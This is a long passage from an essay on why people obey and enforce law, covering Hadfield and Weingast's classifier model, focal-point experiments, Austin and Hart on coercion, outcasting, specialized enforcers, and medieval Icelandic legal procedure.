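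A buyer deciding whether the sage is worth supporting has to estimate r, and estimating it to within ten percentage points can take about a hundred hypothetical cases. Twenty buyers would therefore need to ask roughly 2,000 questions. If the sage answers them in public, competitors learn the buyers' plans, but if it answers in private, the verdicts are not common knowledge and cannot coordinate a boycott.

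None of this comes from the proposition, which assumes that consulting R is free. A language model that cost almost nothing to consult would weaken the objections about cost and capacity, but not the one about privacy.

Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the classifier should use impersonal reasoning, meaning that anyone who applies it to the same facts reaches the same verdict. The parties can then work out most cases themselves. A therefore cannot offer its own private judgment as R, since nobody else could reproduce it.

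Hadfield and Weingast add that the people who issue the verdicts must be neutral, with no stake in the outcome. Raz had argued that it is futile to follow the law if the courts decide for other reasons. Their version of his argument is that self-interest and other extraneous influences make verdicts harder to predict. Secret bribes do have this effect, but a judge who always rules for guild members is perfectly predictable. In the model, buyers have a reason to reject such a judge only if the bias causes someone whose help is needed to fall below the threshold, so the model supports predictability more strongly than fairness.

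The last attribute concerns how the institution hears cases. Fuller required rulers to publish their rules. Jeremy Waldron, a more recent legal philosopher, also wanted impartial hearings at which people can present evidence and arguments and receive reasons for the decision. Hadfield and Weingast side with Waldron because buyers differ. A manufacturer that keeps no stock may be the only party that knows why a two-day delay ruined a shipment. Unless it can explain this to the institution, R may keep treating such delays as harmless, and the manufacturer has less reason to support it. If the institution then gives its reasons in public, other buyers and sellers can revise their predictions. This is plausible, but the model includes only a complaint and a verdict, without a hearing.

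### Enforcing useless or harmful rules

An institution could have all these attributes and still announce bad rules. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, gave the best-known argument that punishment can keep such rules in force. In one of their two models, people punish free riders but tolerate cooperators who leave the punishing to others. Punishment then remains fairly rare because of the second-order free-rider problem, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain. In the other model, people also punish cooperators who fail to punish, and then any behavior can persist. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this extra punishment a questionable assumption about real people.

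Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, restate the result for a group of n people who enforce one norm while a newcomer tries to follow and enforce another. The newcomer does better than the others only if

(c₁ − b₁/n) − (c₂ − b₂/n) > (n−1)(p+k).

Here a person loses c₁ by following the old norm or c₂ by following the new one, and each member gains b₁/n or b₂/n, respectively, when one person does so. The newcomer loses p to punishment from each of the other members and k by punishing each of them in return.

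In a group of twenty, each member loses 5 by following a custom that helps nobody. Following the alternative also loses a member 5, but each person who follows it gives every member a benefit of 2. If all twenty switched, each would gain 40. A lone newcomer who follows the alternative gains only 2 and, if p is 1 and k is 0.5, loses 28.5 through conflict with the nineteen others. The useless custom survives because the formula includes only the newcomer's own share of the benefit.

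People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, put people in groups of four and let them contribute money to a common pool. In one version the pool paid back what the group had put in, and in another it paid back only 80 percent. Contributions to the break-even pool averaged 5.6 units per round when members could punish each other and 1.6 when they could not. For the losing pool, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7. High contributors did most of the punishing, and they mostly punished low contributors. With the losing pool, people in groups that could punish finished an average of 10.8 units poorer than people in groups that could not.

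In a second experiment, more than half of the participants said most people would consider it inappropriate to contribute nothing to the losing pool. No institution had announced such a rule. Participants may have carried it over from ordinary life, where contributing usually helps. Those who saw records of heavier punishment judged non-contributors more harshly, which suggests that enforcement can make a harmful norm look more legitimate.

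Hadfield and Weingast's model is less permissive than Boyd and Richerson's second model. Its buyers do not punish non-punishers, and none of them boycotts for an R that offers too little protection. This filter removes useless classifiers, but it is weak because a buyer may need R to catch only one wrong in nine, and C's interests do not count. The model also cannot show what happens when R condemns harmless conduct, since no buyer would complain.

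Many evolutionary theorists look for a stronger filter in competition between groups. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, a review, accepts that punishment can sustain food taboos and even female genital cutting, and credits competition between groups with favoring the more beneficial norms. Hadfield and Weingast mention a similar possibility for institutions, since medieval merchants could often choose among several legal systems. But this competition works against uniqueness, because merchants who are still choosing may not all be consulting the same R.

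### Changing the rules without losing support

Even a good rule may need replacing when circumstances change. In the group of twenty, a newcomer could start a switch to a new rule by treating the others so unpleasantly that they gave in. Noblit and Hadfield calculate when this would work and call the conditions highly restrictive. A member who gives in escapes conflict with the newcomer but comes into conflict with the other eighteen members. With the same numbers, conflict with the newcomer would have to lower a member's payoff by more than 25, compared with 1.5 for conflict with an ordinary member.

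The model has no legal institutions, and a recognized classifier could make rules easier to change. It can announce a new rule to all twenty members at once, so nobody has to adopt it before the others do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) follows Hart, as well as Hadfield and Weingast, in treating this capacity for deliberate change as what distinguishes legal norms. By that definition, trade associations and even corporate human resources departments make law.

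But an institution that uses this power freely undermines the stability that makes people willing to enforce its rules. Hadfield and Weingast's answer is the open process, in which parties bring new circumstances to the institution and it extends R by reasoning from the existing record. The rules change while the method stays the same. Hayek called this capacity adaptive efficiency. The process suits gradual change, such as treating short delays as wrongful once manufacturers stop keeping stock. It works less well when reasoning from the old rules clearly leads to the wrong result, because the institution must then either break with its record or keep enforcing a bad rule.

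A reform meant to improve protection can destroy the arrangement even if it raises the average r. Suppose it raises A's r from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers B's from 0.2 to 0.1. B's r is now below the threshold of 0.11, so B stops boycotting and the seller goes back to cheating both buyers.

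## When an announcement alone changes behavior

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers lose money whenever they boycott, so the classifier has to offer them something that makes the loss worthwhile. Some rules require no such sacrifice. In a new country with no driving customs, people would follow a rule to keep right even without enforcement, because breaking it would risk a head-on collision. Several economists and legal scholars have built theories of law on cases like this. They accept that penalties matter too. But hardly anyone thinks penalties explain all obedience to law, and Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, doubts that they are even the usual reason people obey.

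### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the underlying idea of a focal point, an outcome people choose because they expect others to choose it. He asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had agreed only on the day. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked just as well, but people picked these because they expected the other person to pick them.

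A third party can create a focal point by suggesting one. If a department store puts up signs telling separated shoppers to meet at the fountain, the shoppers have good reason to go there, whatever they think of the store. In Schelling's harder example, a bystander starts directing cars at a busy crossroads where the traffic light has failed. The drivers' interests conflict because each wants to go first. But if two drivers can both see the bystander wave one of them through, the other expects that car to move and does better to stop.

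### Deciding who yields

Game theorists call the drivers' problem Hawk-Dove. Two people claim the same thing, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to insist (Hawk) or yield (Dove). In this version, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's:

| | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| You insist | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| You yield | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

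In two of the four outcomes, one player insists, the other yields, and neither would gain by switching. If both yield, either could gain 2 by insisting instead. With no guidance about who should yield, each may insist half the time. A player who insists then gets −2 or 4 with equal chance, and one who yields gets 0 or 2, so both choices average 1. Both players insist, and therefore fight, in one encounter out of four. If they let a public coin toss decide who yields, one gets 4 and the other 0, so they average 2 and never fight.

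The loser of the toss gets 0, whereas his expected payoff without a toss would have been 1. He can't recover the 1 by ignoring the result, because he gets −2 if both players insist. Yielding can be his better choice even if he isn't certain that the other player will insist. If p is the chance that the other player insists, his expected payoff is 4 − 6p from insisting and 2 − 2p from yielding, so yielding is better whenever p is above one half. An announcement that raises his estimate of p from 50 to 60 percent is enough to make yielding the better choice.

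All this depends on a fight being worse than giving way. Suppose mutual insistence gave each player 1 instead of −2. The game would then be a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by insisting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual yielding to mutual insistence. Announcing that both should yield cannot by itself sustain cooperation in such a game, because a player who expects the other to obey gets 2 by obeying and 4 by disobeying.

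### From traffic to law

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argued in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that laws and court rulings can work like the bystander's hand signals. Expressive theories attribute some of law's influence to what it tells people, apart from any penalty. Two neighbors who dispute a boundary each want the land, but both may prefer losing it to a violent quarrel. Divorcing parents may each want custody but consider a lawsuit that uses up their child's college savings the worst outcome. In such disputes, a known rule about who is in the right gives the other party a reason to back down.

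The rule has to be public and clear enough that both sides read it the same way. It also has to compete with older focal points, especially custom. In parts of India and Kenya, for example, British colonial laws went unenforced because they contradicted local norms.

Robert Cooter, another legal scholar, describes an airport terminal where people commonly smoke until the authorities put up signs forbidding it. Smoking then stops, although no official enforces the ban. In Cooter's account, the signs change what smokers expect from the people around them. Signs telling owners to clean up after their dogs work less well and leave some mess on the sidewalks, perhaps because often no one is watching. The airport is closer to decentralized enforcement than the crossroads is, since a smoker who ignores the sign risks complaints from strangers.

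### Spinners and leaders in the laboratory

Cooter and the economist Iris Bohnet tested the idea in a game where everyone did best if they all chose the same option. They added a "punishment" of a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 cents to the inferior option, and raised its ordinary payoff by 20 cents to compensate. More people then chose the better option, although the average value of the inferior one had not changed. But McAdams and Nadler (2003) point out in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* that people who dislike risk would have avoided the fine anyway. The players also all wanted the same outcome, unlike the parties to a legal dispute, which one side loses.

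McAdams and Nadler's own experiment, published in 2005, therefore used Hawk-Dove. They recruited 103 undergraduates for eight sessions. Eight students served as leaders, and the others played about nine rounds, each time against a different anonymous opponent. The dollar payoffs were half those in the table above.

Two sessions had no announcement. In two others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round to choose who should insist and who should yield. In the remaining four, a leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. Some leaders were chosen by lottery and others for scoring highest on a quiz about a recent election. The experimenters secretly told the leaders what to write. They also told the players that they were free to ignore the recommendation.

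Without an announcement, 51 percent of players' choices matched what the announcement would have recommended, about what chance would produce. Players followed announcements from the spinner 65 percent of the time, from the lottery winners 74 percent and from the quiz winners 76 percent. All three sources clearly had an effect, but among them only the difference between the spinner and the quiz winners was statistically significant. Even that difference is uncertain, because each condition had only two sessions and one unusually obedient group could have raised a condition's average.

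Compliance at this level would still leave a good deal of fighting. If everyone followed the recommendation 76 percent of the time, whether told to insist or to yield, both players would insist in about 18 percent of encounters, compared with 25 percent without guidance. With the payoffs in the table, the average would rise from 1 to about 1.3, well short of 2. The students probably did somewhat better, because they were more willing to follow advice to yield than advice to insist.

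The announcements also affected what players considered fair. On a seven-point scale, they rated opponents' choices 5.30 on average when opponents followed the announcement and 4.54 when they did not. They particularly disliked opponents who insisted after being told to yield. McAdams and Nadler suggest that law may gain some of its legitimacy in the same way, because people come to feel obliged to do what others expect of them.

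### Two imagined disputes

That experiment involved no law, so McAdams and Nadler (2008) used imagined legal disputes in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*. In the first, 361 people recruited online read that a thief had taken their kitten and that a stranger named Morgan had bought it at a market without knowing it was stolen. A neutral person was looking after the cat. The participant and Morgan each had to write down whether they insisted on having it, without seeing the other's answer.

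Some participants read that no court had ever decided such a case. Others read that an old ruling made Morgan the owner, but that a lawsuit would be too expensive for either side and the police would not get involved. McAdams and Nadler also varied what would happen if both insisted. In the Hawk-Dove version, the cat went to a faraway shelter that might put it down. In the prisoners' dilemma version, it went to a responsible new owner far away, an outcome each claimant preferred to giving in while the other insisted.

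The ruling should have mattered equally in both versions if people obeyed it simply out of respect for law, but only in Hawk-Dove if it worked as a focal point. The share who insisted fell from 44 to 27 percent in Hawk-Dove and from 66 to 64 percent in the prisoners' dilemma. The focal-point theory predicts this pattern, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The 97 participants who said they had chosen according to who deserved the cat paid almost no attention to the ruling.

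The second dispute involved 92 law students negotiating a contract. The parties had agreed on everything except what a party who broke the contract would have to pay, and each would write down one final proposal. If the proposals differed, there would be no contract. Some students learned that the law's default rule, which applies when a contract leaves the matter open, favored the other side's proposal. Learning this reduced the share who insisted on their own proposal from 72 to 42 percent when both parties preferred any contract to none, and from 90 to 78 percent when both preferred no contract to the other side's terms.

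McAdams and Nadler report that the rule's effect differed significantly between the two situations, but the percentages do not seem to support this. The drops differ by 18 percentage points, and with about 23 students in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 17 points. The results from the two disputes therefore support the focal-point theory less firmly than the spinner results do. In both disputes, people were also only imagining what they would do.

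The effect of an announcement alone is hard to test in the field because, when a law draws attention to an outcome, penalties and respect for authority usually influence behavior too. International courts come closest to separating these influences because no world police force enforces their rulings. McAdams and the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg found that states comply with the International Court of Justice most often in disputes where they need to coordinate. But states choose which disputes to take to court, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

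### Why police and judges obey

The bystander at the crossroads commands no officers, but most laws rely on officials to enforce them. In *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu asks why a new speed limit, which is only ink on paper, should make drivers slow down and make a traffic warden chase those who do not. The usual economic answer is that drivers weigh the fine against the time saved. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, Basu objects that this treats the warden and the judge as robots who automatically do their jobs, when they have aims of their own and also need a reason to act.

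Basu argues that officials enforce the law because of what they expect of each other. A police officer who lets speeders go may lose pay if the local court objects, and the court has reason to object if it expects trouble from a higher court for failing to do so. The chain does not need a ruler at the top who acts without such pressure, because it can close into a circle. Basu gives the example of caste. A person who does not believe in caste may still follow its rules for fear of ostracism, and the people who would ostracize him may do so for fear of being ostracized themselves. Hadfield and Weingast chose not to rely on people punishing those who fail to punish. Such punishment is more plausible among officials, whose superiors can discipline them one at a time.

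*Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016) describes a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and every action physically open to them. Passing a law adds no actions to this game and doesn't change the physical results of any action. A jailer could lock someone up before the law passed and can refuse to do so afterwards. If people care only about physical outcomes, and the law gives them no new information about the world, every pattern of behavior that was an equilibrium before the law is still one afterwards, and the law can only help people settle on one of them.

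It follows that a society could obey a law that does not exist or ignore one that does. Mailath and colleagues give an example of each. People in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory, and merchants in Connecticut openly sold contraceptives despite a state ban. The argument leaves out guilt, which Mailath and colleagues acknowledge can make people obey a law for its own sake.

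They define authority as the ability to make something happen by saying it, given how others will respond. A frail Mafia boss has authority if his men obey him because they fear one another. This definition does not explain why people listen to one speaker and ignore another. The University of Nottingham's *Sources of authority* outlines their later project on leaders who need a reputation for being obeyed. Such a leader sometimes has to choose between the best recommendation and one that people will follow.

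*Republic of Beliefs* (Dasgupta and Radoniqi, 2021) tested Basu's idea on 288 students in Kosovo, where many people regard the courts as corrupt. One player, an official, could demand a bribe for a service that another player, a citizen, was entitled to. At first, both could be fined if the bribe was discovered. Officials demanded fewer bribes when only the official could be fined and the citizen would get the money back. In a further version, the official could offer a share of the bribe to a third player, a judge, who could then raise the chance of the bribe going undiscovered to 80 percent. Bribe demands returned to about their original level.

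The judge kept any money offered whether or not they helped the official, and so had no financial reason to choose either. Honest and corrupt judging were both equilibria, as Basu's theory requires, and the officials apparently expected the corrupt one. But Dasgupta and Radoniqi did not measure those expectations, and adding the judge also gave officials a new way to escape punishment. The experiment shows that a law loses force when enforcers are free to ignore it. It did not test whether an announcement could have moved the players to the honest equilibrium, which would require changing the announcement while keeping the judge's powers the same.

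### Coordinating on punishment

McAdams and Nadler see a role for announcements even in a prisoners' dilemma, if people play it repeatedly. Residents around a bay who want to prevent overfishing could limit the number of licenses, the catch per person or the days of fishing. Fear of retaliation could sustain any of these limits, but the residents have to settle on one to know whose fishing calls for retaliation. They can settle on the limit that is announced, and the threat of retaliation then makes them keep to it.

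Hadfield and Weingast model that threat, and they distinguish their model from focal-point theories in two ways. First, most focal-point theories, though not Basu's, are about coordination among the people whose conduct the rule governs, such as the two drivers. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the rule governs the seller, but only the buyers have to coordinate, because they must decide whether to punish cheating. The seller gains by cheating unless the buyers punish it, so an announcement alone that cheating is wrong gives it no reason to stop.

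The second difference is that coordination is necessary but not sufficient in their model. The payoffs in Hawk-Dove guarantee that there is something to coordinate on, but here that depends on the classifier. In the running example, if the classifier condemns half of what each buyer considers wrong, each wants to join a boycott if the other does, and a public verdict can coordinate them much as the bystander's signal coordinates the drivers. If it condemns only one in twenty of those wrongs, even a joint boycott leaves the buyers worse off, so no announcement can make it worthwhile.

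The two camps also disagree about how often coordination is enough by itself. McAdams and Nadler call the need for coordination pervasive, because many disputes could end in a fight or a lawsuit that both sides want to avoid. Hadfield and Weingast think coordination alone is probably rarely enough. The answer depends largely on the kind of wrong. Boundary quarrels often fit the Hawk-Dove game, but fraud and theft usually do not, since the wrongdoer may have little to fear from the victim alone.

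The theories also differ in how biased a classifier can be and still be followed. In Hawk-Dove, a classifier can tell the same player to yield every time. That player gets 0 in each encounter, less than the 1 he could expect without any guidance, but yielding is still his best choice as long as he expects the other player to insist. Hadfield and Weingast's classifier cannot treat a buyer this way if the boycott needs that buyer's help.

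## Law as a command backed by force

A thief with nothing to fear from the victim gains by stealing, regardless of what anyone has announced about theft. The traditional explanation for why people still obey laws against theft is that the state punishes those who break them. Hadfield and Weingast reject official punishment as a definition of law, but such punishment handles some cases better than the two buyers in their model can.

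### Commands and penalties

The English legal philosopher John Austin gave this view its classic form in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defined a law as a general command from a sovereign. To command is to express a wish while being willing and able to harm anyone who ignores it, and Austin called this harm a sanction. A sovereign is a person or body that most of the community habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else. By this definition, a guild that can only call for a boycott does not make law. Nations do not make law by signing treaties either, because no sovereign rules over them, as Hathaway and Shapiro explain in *Outcasting* (2011).

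In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modeled a rational offender as someone who compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The seller in the earlier example saves 30 by cheating one buyer. If an inspector catches one cheat in ten and the fine is 400, cheating costs the seller 40 on average, so the seller delivers properly. If the inspector catches only one in twenty, the average cost falls to 20 and cheating becomes profitable. The state can restore the deterrent by hiring more inspectors or, more cheaply, by doubling the fine, provided the seller can afford it.

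With an inspector, the buyers no longer have to agree on what counts as cheating or give up any purchases. A seller who ships a bad batch to both of them saves 60. A joint boycott would take away only 54, but the two fines the seller now risks average 80 together. The inspector can also choose to give a peasant whose help nobody needs the same protection as everyone else.

### The gunman and the puzzled man

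H. L. A. Hart objected that Austin's sovereign resembles a gunman who demands a wallet. The victim may have no real choice about handing it over, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to do so. A threat therefore cannot create a legal obligation. Hart also noted that many laws threaten no one. The law of wills sets out how people can leave their property to others and does not punish those who never make a will. Legislators pass statutes that bind themselves, though nobody can command himself. The United States has a legal system, but nobody there holds the unlimited power of Austin's sovereign.

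In *The Force of Law* (2015), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer concedes much of Hart's argument. He agrees that people who accept a set of rules, whether of law, chess or fashion, can have obligations under it without any threat. He also revives Austin's suggestion that the invalidity of a will is a kind of penalty for ignoring the formalities. But his main reply, which he also makes in the article *Was Austin Right after All?*, is that Hart's victory depends on a contested idea of what legal theory is for. If legal theory should describe only what every possible legal system must have, it can leave coercion out, because one can imagine a society of angels who obey their courts without penalties. But coercion is central to explaining the legal systems people actually live under, because practically all of them use it.

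Schauer also thinks legal philosophers have overestimated how many people obey the law simply because it is the law. Hart described a "puzzled man" who wants to know what the law requires so that he can do it. *How to Explain Things with Force* (Greenberg, 2016), a review of Schauer's book, explains why Schauer believes such people are rare. Most people would avoid cannibalism even if it were legal, and many who are tempted to steal hold back because they think stealing is wrong. Their behavior conforms to the law, but the law does not cause it. To find genuine obedience, one has to look for people who do what the law requires even though, without the law, they would have thought it right to do something else.

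The evidence for such obedience is thin. Schauer lists legal duties that more than half of people ignore when officials do little to enforce them. These duties include reporting for jury duty, licensing pets, staying out of carpool lanes, paying fares on transit systems that rely on honesty, and paying tax on income that nobody else has reported.

Greenberg replies that Schauer has overlooked a third reason for compliance besides fear and blind obedience, because a law can change what is morally right. Once a law requires everyone to keep right, driving on the left endangers people. Once most residents pay a tax for a shared drain, it is unfair to use the drain without paying. Someone who complies for these reasons is acting morally, but would have behaved differently without the law. Miotto, in *The Good, The Bad, and The Puzzled*, argues that the common belief that most people comply partly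 out of fear of sanctions rests on unsupported empirical assumptions. Schauer's list shows that some laws fail without enforcement, but not how much of the compliance with other laws is due to fear.

Schauer also uses "coercion" broadly. His sanctions include shaming and expulsion as well as fines and prison, and he is willing to count New York's diamond dealers and the American Contract Bridge League as having legal systems. A joint boycott by two buyers would therefore be coercive in his sense. Hadfield and Weingast could accept most of his argument about sanctions and still disagree with Austin about who has to impose them.

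### Why enforcers enforce

Becker's calculation assumes that the inspector is honest. A seller caught cheating would pay up to 400 to escape the fine. If the inspector accepts a bribe of 100, cheating costs the seller only 10 on average and becomes profitable again. Doubling the fine doesn't help, because the seller still pays only the bribe, though the inspector can now demand a larger one. In 1974, Becker and the economist George Stigler suggested paying enforcers so well that they would not risk dismissal for a bribe. This works only if someone is willing to dismiss corrupt enforcers. Basu's answer was that officials can enforce the rules on each other if each expects the others to do their jobs, but they could just as well expect each other to take bribes.

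In the later *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?*, Hadfield and Weingast argue that even a state with police needs private enforcement to sustain the rule of law. A government that depends on ordinary people to help punish wrongdoers must offer them general, clear and stable rules, or they will stop helping. If it can punish without them, it no longer has that reason for restraint. In the running example, fines that average 40 deter the seller whether or not the buyers cooperate, so the government can stop protecting one buyer and still use fines to protect the other.

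Evidence that police deter crime does not refute this argument, because the argument is about the rule of law, and a dictator's police may deter theft very effectively. Still, the 2012 model cannot show that governments abandon the legal attributes when they no longer need private enforcers. Governments also depend on taxpayers, soldiers and, in democracies, voters, any of whom might insist on fair rules. Econlib cites Magna Carta as historical support, since it appealed to "the community of the realm" and confirmed existing legal practices. But the charter also required consent to taxation, and a king who needs his subjects' money may restrain himself even if they never punish a wrongdoer.

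In *What's "Private" about the Rule of Law?*, the legal scholar Lisa Austin (2016) asks whether enforcement that bypasses individuals' cooperation might erode a state's own compliance with the rule of law. A speed camera, for instance, works without a witness coming forward or a neighbor disapproving. If such enforcement does have this effect, more efficient policing could be dangerous.

### Outcasting

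Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, both professors at Yale Law School, answer a modern version of Austin's doubts about international law, which holds that it cannot be real law because it has no police. They reply that these critics treat modern states as the model for all law. They call the main alternative outcasting, which means enforcing rules by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. They find it in the medieval church's excommunications, Icelandic outlawry and many modern treaties.

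Hathaway and Shapiro compare systems of enforcement by tracing what happens when people keep disobeying. A driver who parks illegally gets a ticket. If the driver doesn't pay, the city may order an employer to withhold the money from wages, and if the employer refuses, officials may seize property. They call such a series of rules an enforcement chain. The critics count a system as law only if at least one link in its typical chain lets its own officials use physical force. Outcasting doesn't use physical force, and it often doesn't rely on the system's own officials either, because outsiders can do the excluding.

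The World Trade Organization does both. Its panels decide whether a member has broken the trade rules. If the losing state refuses to comply, the WTO can authorize the state that complained to impose tariffs in return. The WTO cannot collect these tariffs itself. This arrangement depends on a working classifier. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing state could stall a ruling by appealing. The other members still had the power to impose tariffs, but they could no longer count on a final ruling to authorize them.

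The injured state imposes the tariffs itself, so this is not third-party punishment. Hathaway and Shapiro describe other treaties that bring in uninvolved states when the injured one could not do enough damage alone. They explain the design of these systems by the risk that punishers might do too little or too much. When exclusion also harms those who carry it out, the treaty can make it compulsory. When it is too tempting, as tariffs may be for a government that wants to protect its own industries, the treaty can require a ruling first or limit the response to the size of the injury.

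Making exclusion compulsory only adds another rule that someone needs a reason to enforce. Hathaway and Shapiro show that law can operate by exclusion, while Hadfield and Weingast try to explain why anyone would accept the burden of excluding others. Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has limits. It works only against those who have benefits to lose, and it favors the powerful, since a small country's tariffs may barely hurt a large one. It also cannot physically stop someone who is willing to live with the consequences.

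### Neighbors or specialists

Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask when a group does better with specialized enforcers than with punishment by the whole community. In the simplest version of their model, every member is a producer who decides in each period how much effort to put into something that benefits all the others. Each would rather let the others do the work. Without an enforcer, the most effective threat is that everyone will permanently stop contributing if anyone shirks. One member can instead stop producing and become an enforcer, who can harm a shirker, though doing so leaves him somewhat worse off.

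The enforcer chooses to punish because he also benefits from the producers' contributions, and they would all stop contributing if he let an offense pass. Suppose there are four producers, each provides him with 5 per period, and money next period is worth 0.9 times as much as money now. Their future contributions are worth 0.9 × 20 ÷ 0.1 = 180 to him today, so he will bear a cost of up to 180 to punish one offense.

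Without an enforcer, the threat of losing the same 20 per period from four others will persuade a producer to contribute only if contributing costs her at most 18 per period. She bears that cost every period, whereas the enforcer bears his once to preserve the same stream of benefits, so the advantage of having an enforcer grows as people become more patient. It also grows with group size and with the harm he can inflict for a given cost. For a group of five with these numbers, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula implies that the members are sure to be better off without an enforcer if each unit he spends reduces the offender's payoff by less than about 0.02.

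Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that deterrence can weaken if the other producers withhold contributions after an offense, in addition to the enforcer punishing the shirker. Suppose the other producers respond to an offense by providing 10 less to everyone in the next period. The shirker loses 10, but so does the enforcer, who is then willing to spend 10 less on punishing. If each unit he spends reduces the shirker's payoff by 3, she avoids 30 of punishment and loses only 10 in contributions. If each unit reduces her payoff by only 0.5, she avoids 5 and loses 10, so adding the community's punishment strengthens deterrence.

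When enforcement is effective enough, the group should leave offenders entirely to the enforcer and go on cooperating as usual. When it is less effective, the group should add its own punishment to the enforcer's, either by contributing less for a period or, where possible, by ostracizing the offender. Enforcement is more effective when investigating, catching and punishing someone involves less cost and risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this cost is lower in modern societies, which may be why those societies rely more on specialists. They also cite Greif's earlier argument that the public courts of Genoa, the Maghribis' rivals, proved more efficient as trade expanded in the late Middle Ages.

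Enforcers also make cooperation less fragile. If the community punishes by withdrawing all cooperation, one accidental offense can set off a collapse. With enforcers, a collapse requires both an offense and a failure to punish it. If each kind of mistake happens 1 percent of the time, a given producer's offense starts a collapse about once in 10,000 periods instead of once in 100.

These results support half of Hadfield and Weingast's position. Police in the model are motivated by what ordinary people will do if the police fail to act. Even in a hierarchy where enforcers punish those below them, fear of a general collapse has to motivate those at the top. But citizens do not need to punish ordinary offenders when enforcement is effective, and asking them to can leave the group worse off. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky were looking for the way of punishing that produces the most cooperation,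 and did not ask whether the rules would be general or fair. The producers in their model also all know what each person is supposed to contribute, so there are no disputes for a classifier to settle.

### Removing the police or discrediting the courts

Suppose a state dismisses its police and inspectors but keeps its courts, which go on issuing clear rulings that people respect. Compliance should collapse if official force explains it, but if private sanctions do, much of it should survive wherever ordinary people can see an offense and withhold something from the offender.

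If instead the police still punished everyone the courts condemned, but people stopped taking the courts' judgments seriously, Becker's offender would behave as before, because the expected penalty would not have changed. Private boycotts would stop, and compliance should fall to the extent that it depended on them. This is a fair test only if the courts remain accurate. If they began convicting honest sellers half as often as cheats, the seller's expected penalty would be 20 for honesty and 40 for cheating. The difference of 20 is less than the 30 saved by cheating, so even Becker would expect the seller to cheat.

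Schauer's figures on unenforced laws come closest to the first test. The rules on jury duty, pet licenses and unreported income are still in force, but officials seldom enforce them, and more than half of people break them. However, other people rarely notice these offenses, and hardly any who do have a reason to stop dealing with the offender, so Hadfield and Weingast would also expect widespread disobedience. The bribery experiment in Kosovo had a similar limitation. Officials demanded more bribes once a judge could shield them, but no outsiders could punish them instead.

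The nearest evidence for the second test is the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to obey the law if they regard the authorities as legitimate. If legitimacy matters when the risk of punishment is the same, force cannot fully explain obedience. Schauer objects that Tyler mostly studied laws that people already thought were good, so they might have complied for moral reasons. The finding also covers only people's own willingness to obey, so it doesn't show whether they would stop punishing others if they lost respect for the courts.

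Even a real withdrawal of the police would be hard to interpret. Schauer himself points out that where the state backs most laws with penalties, people may conclude that a law without one is not serious. They might then disobey it because they no longer believe that others regard the act as wrong. Societies that never had police don't pose this problem, since nobody there would take the absence of police to mean that a rule had lapsed.

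## Societies without police: Iceland, the California gold camps and the Turkana

Iceland had no king, army or police between its settlement around 870 and its submission to the king of Norway in 1262–64, but it had an elaborate body of law. Chieftains and farmers met for about two weeks each summer at the Althing, an open-air assembly founded around 930. The lawspeaker recited a third of the law there each year, so anyone who attended for three summers in a row could hear all of it. Because hundreds of people listened together, what he recited became common knowledge. He had to tell anyone who asked what the law was, but he did not have to advise them on their lawsuits. He was Iceland's only public official and had no executive powers, as Gogłoza (2018) notes in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to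 generative artificial intelligence* overstates his role when it describes him as overseeing Iceland's private sanctions.

The Lögrétta, a council of chieftains and their advisers that also made new law, settled disagreements about what the law was. In 1117 the Althing decided to put the law in writing, and the work began the next winter at the farm of a chieftain named Haflidi Masson. Copies soon differed, and Grágás, the collective name for the surviving law books, contains a rule for such conflicts. The bishops' copies prevailed over all others. If those disagreed, the one that treated the point at greater length prevailed, and if they were equally long, the copy at Skálholt, the older of the two bishops' seats, did. If the books did not settle the matter, the council voted. This arrangement is very close to Hadfield and Weingast's authoritative steward, and it worked without a government.

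Separate courts applied the law to individual cases. Each quarter of the country had its own court at the Althing, and the chieftains chose its thirty-six judges from among the farmers. Six dissenting judges could deadlock a case. Around 1005 the Althing added a Fifth Court, which could resolve deadlocks by simple majority.

### From injury to outlawry

Iceland had no public prosecutor, so the victim of a wounding, or the relatives of someone killed, had to bring the case themselves. It usually went as follows:

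1. The victim declared the injury before witnesses.
2. He summoned the attacker and called a panel of neighbors, often five or nine, to attend the assembly.
3. At the assembly he announced the suit in public and presented it to the judges. The neighbors stated what had happened.
4. The judges gave their verdict. For serious wrongs the penalty was outlawry, either three years' exile or full outlawry for life.
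5. Within about two weeks of the assembly, the winner held a second court near the outlaw's farm to divide up his property.

After that, enforcement was up to everyone. It was an offense to feed a full outlaw, shelter him or carry him out of the country, and anyone could kill him without owing compensation. An outlaw could work off his own sentence by killing other outlaws. The winner of a case could pay someone else to carry out the verdict.

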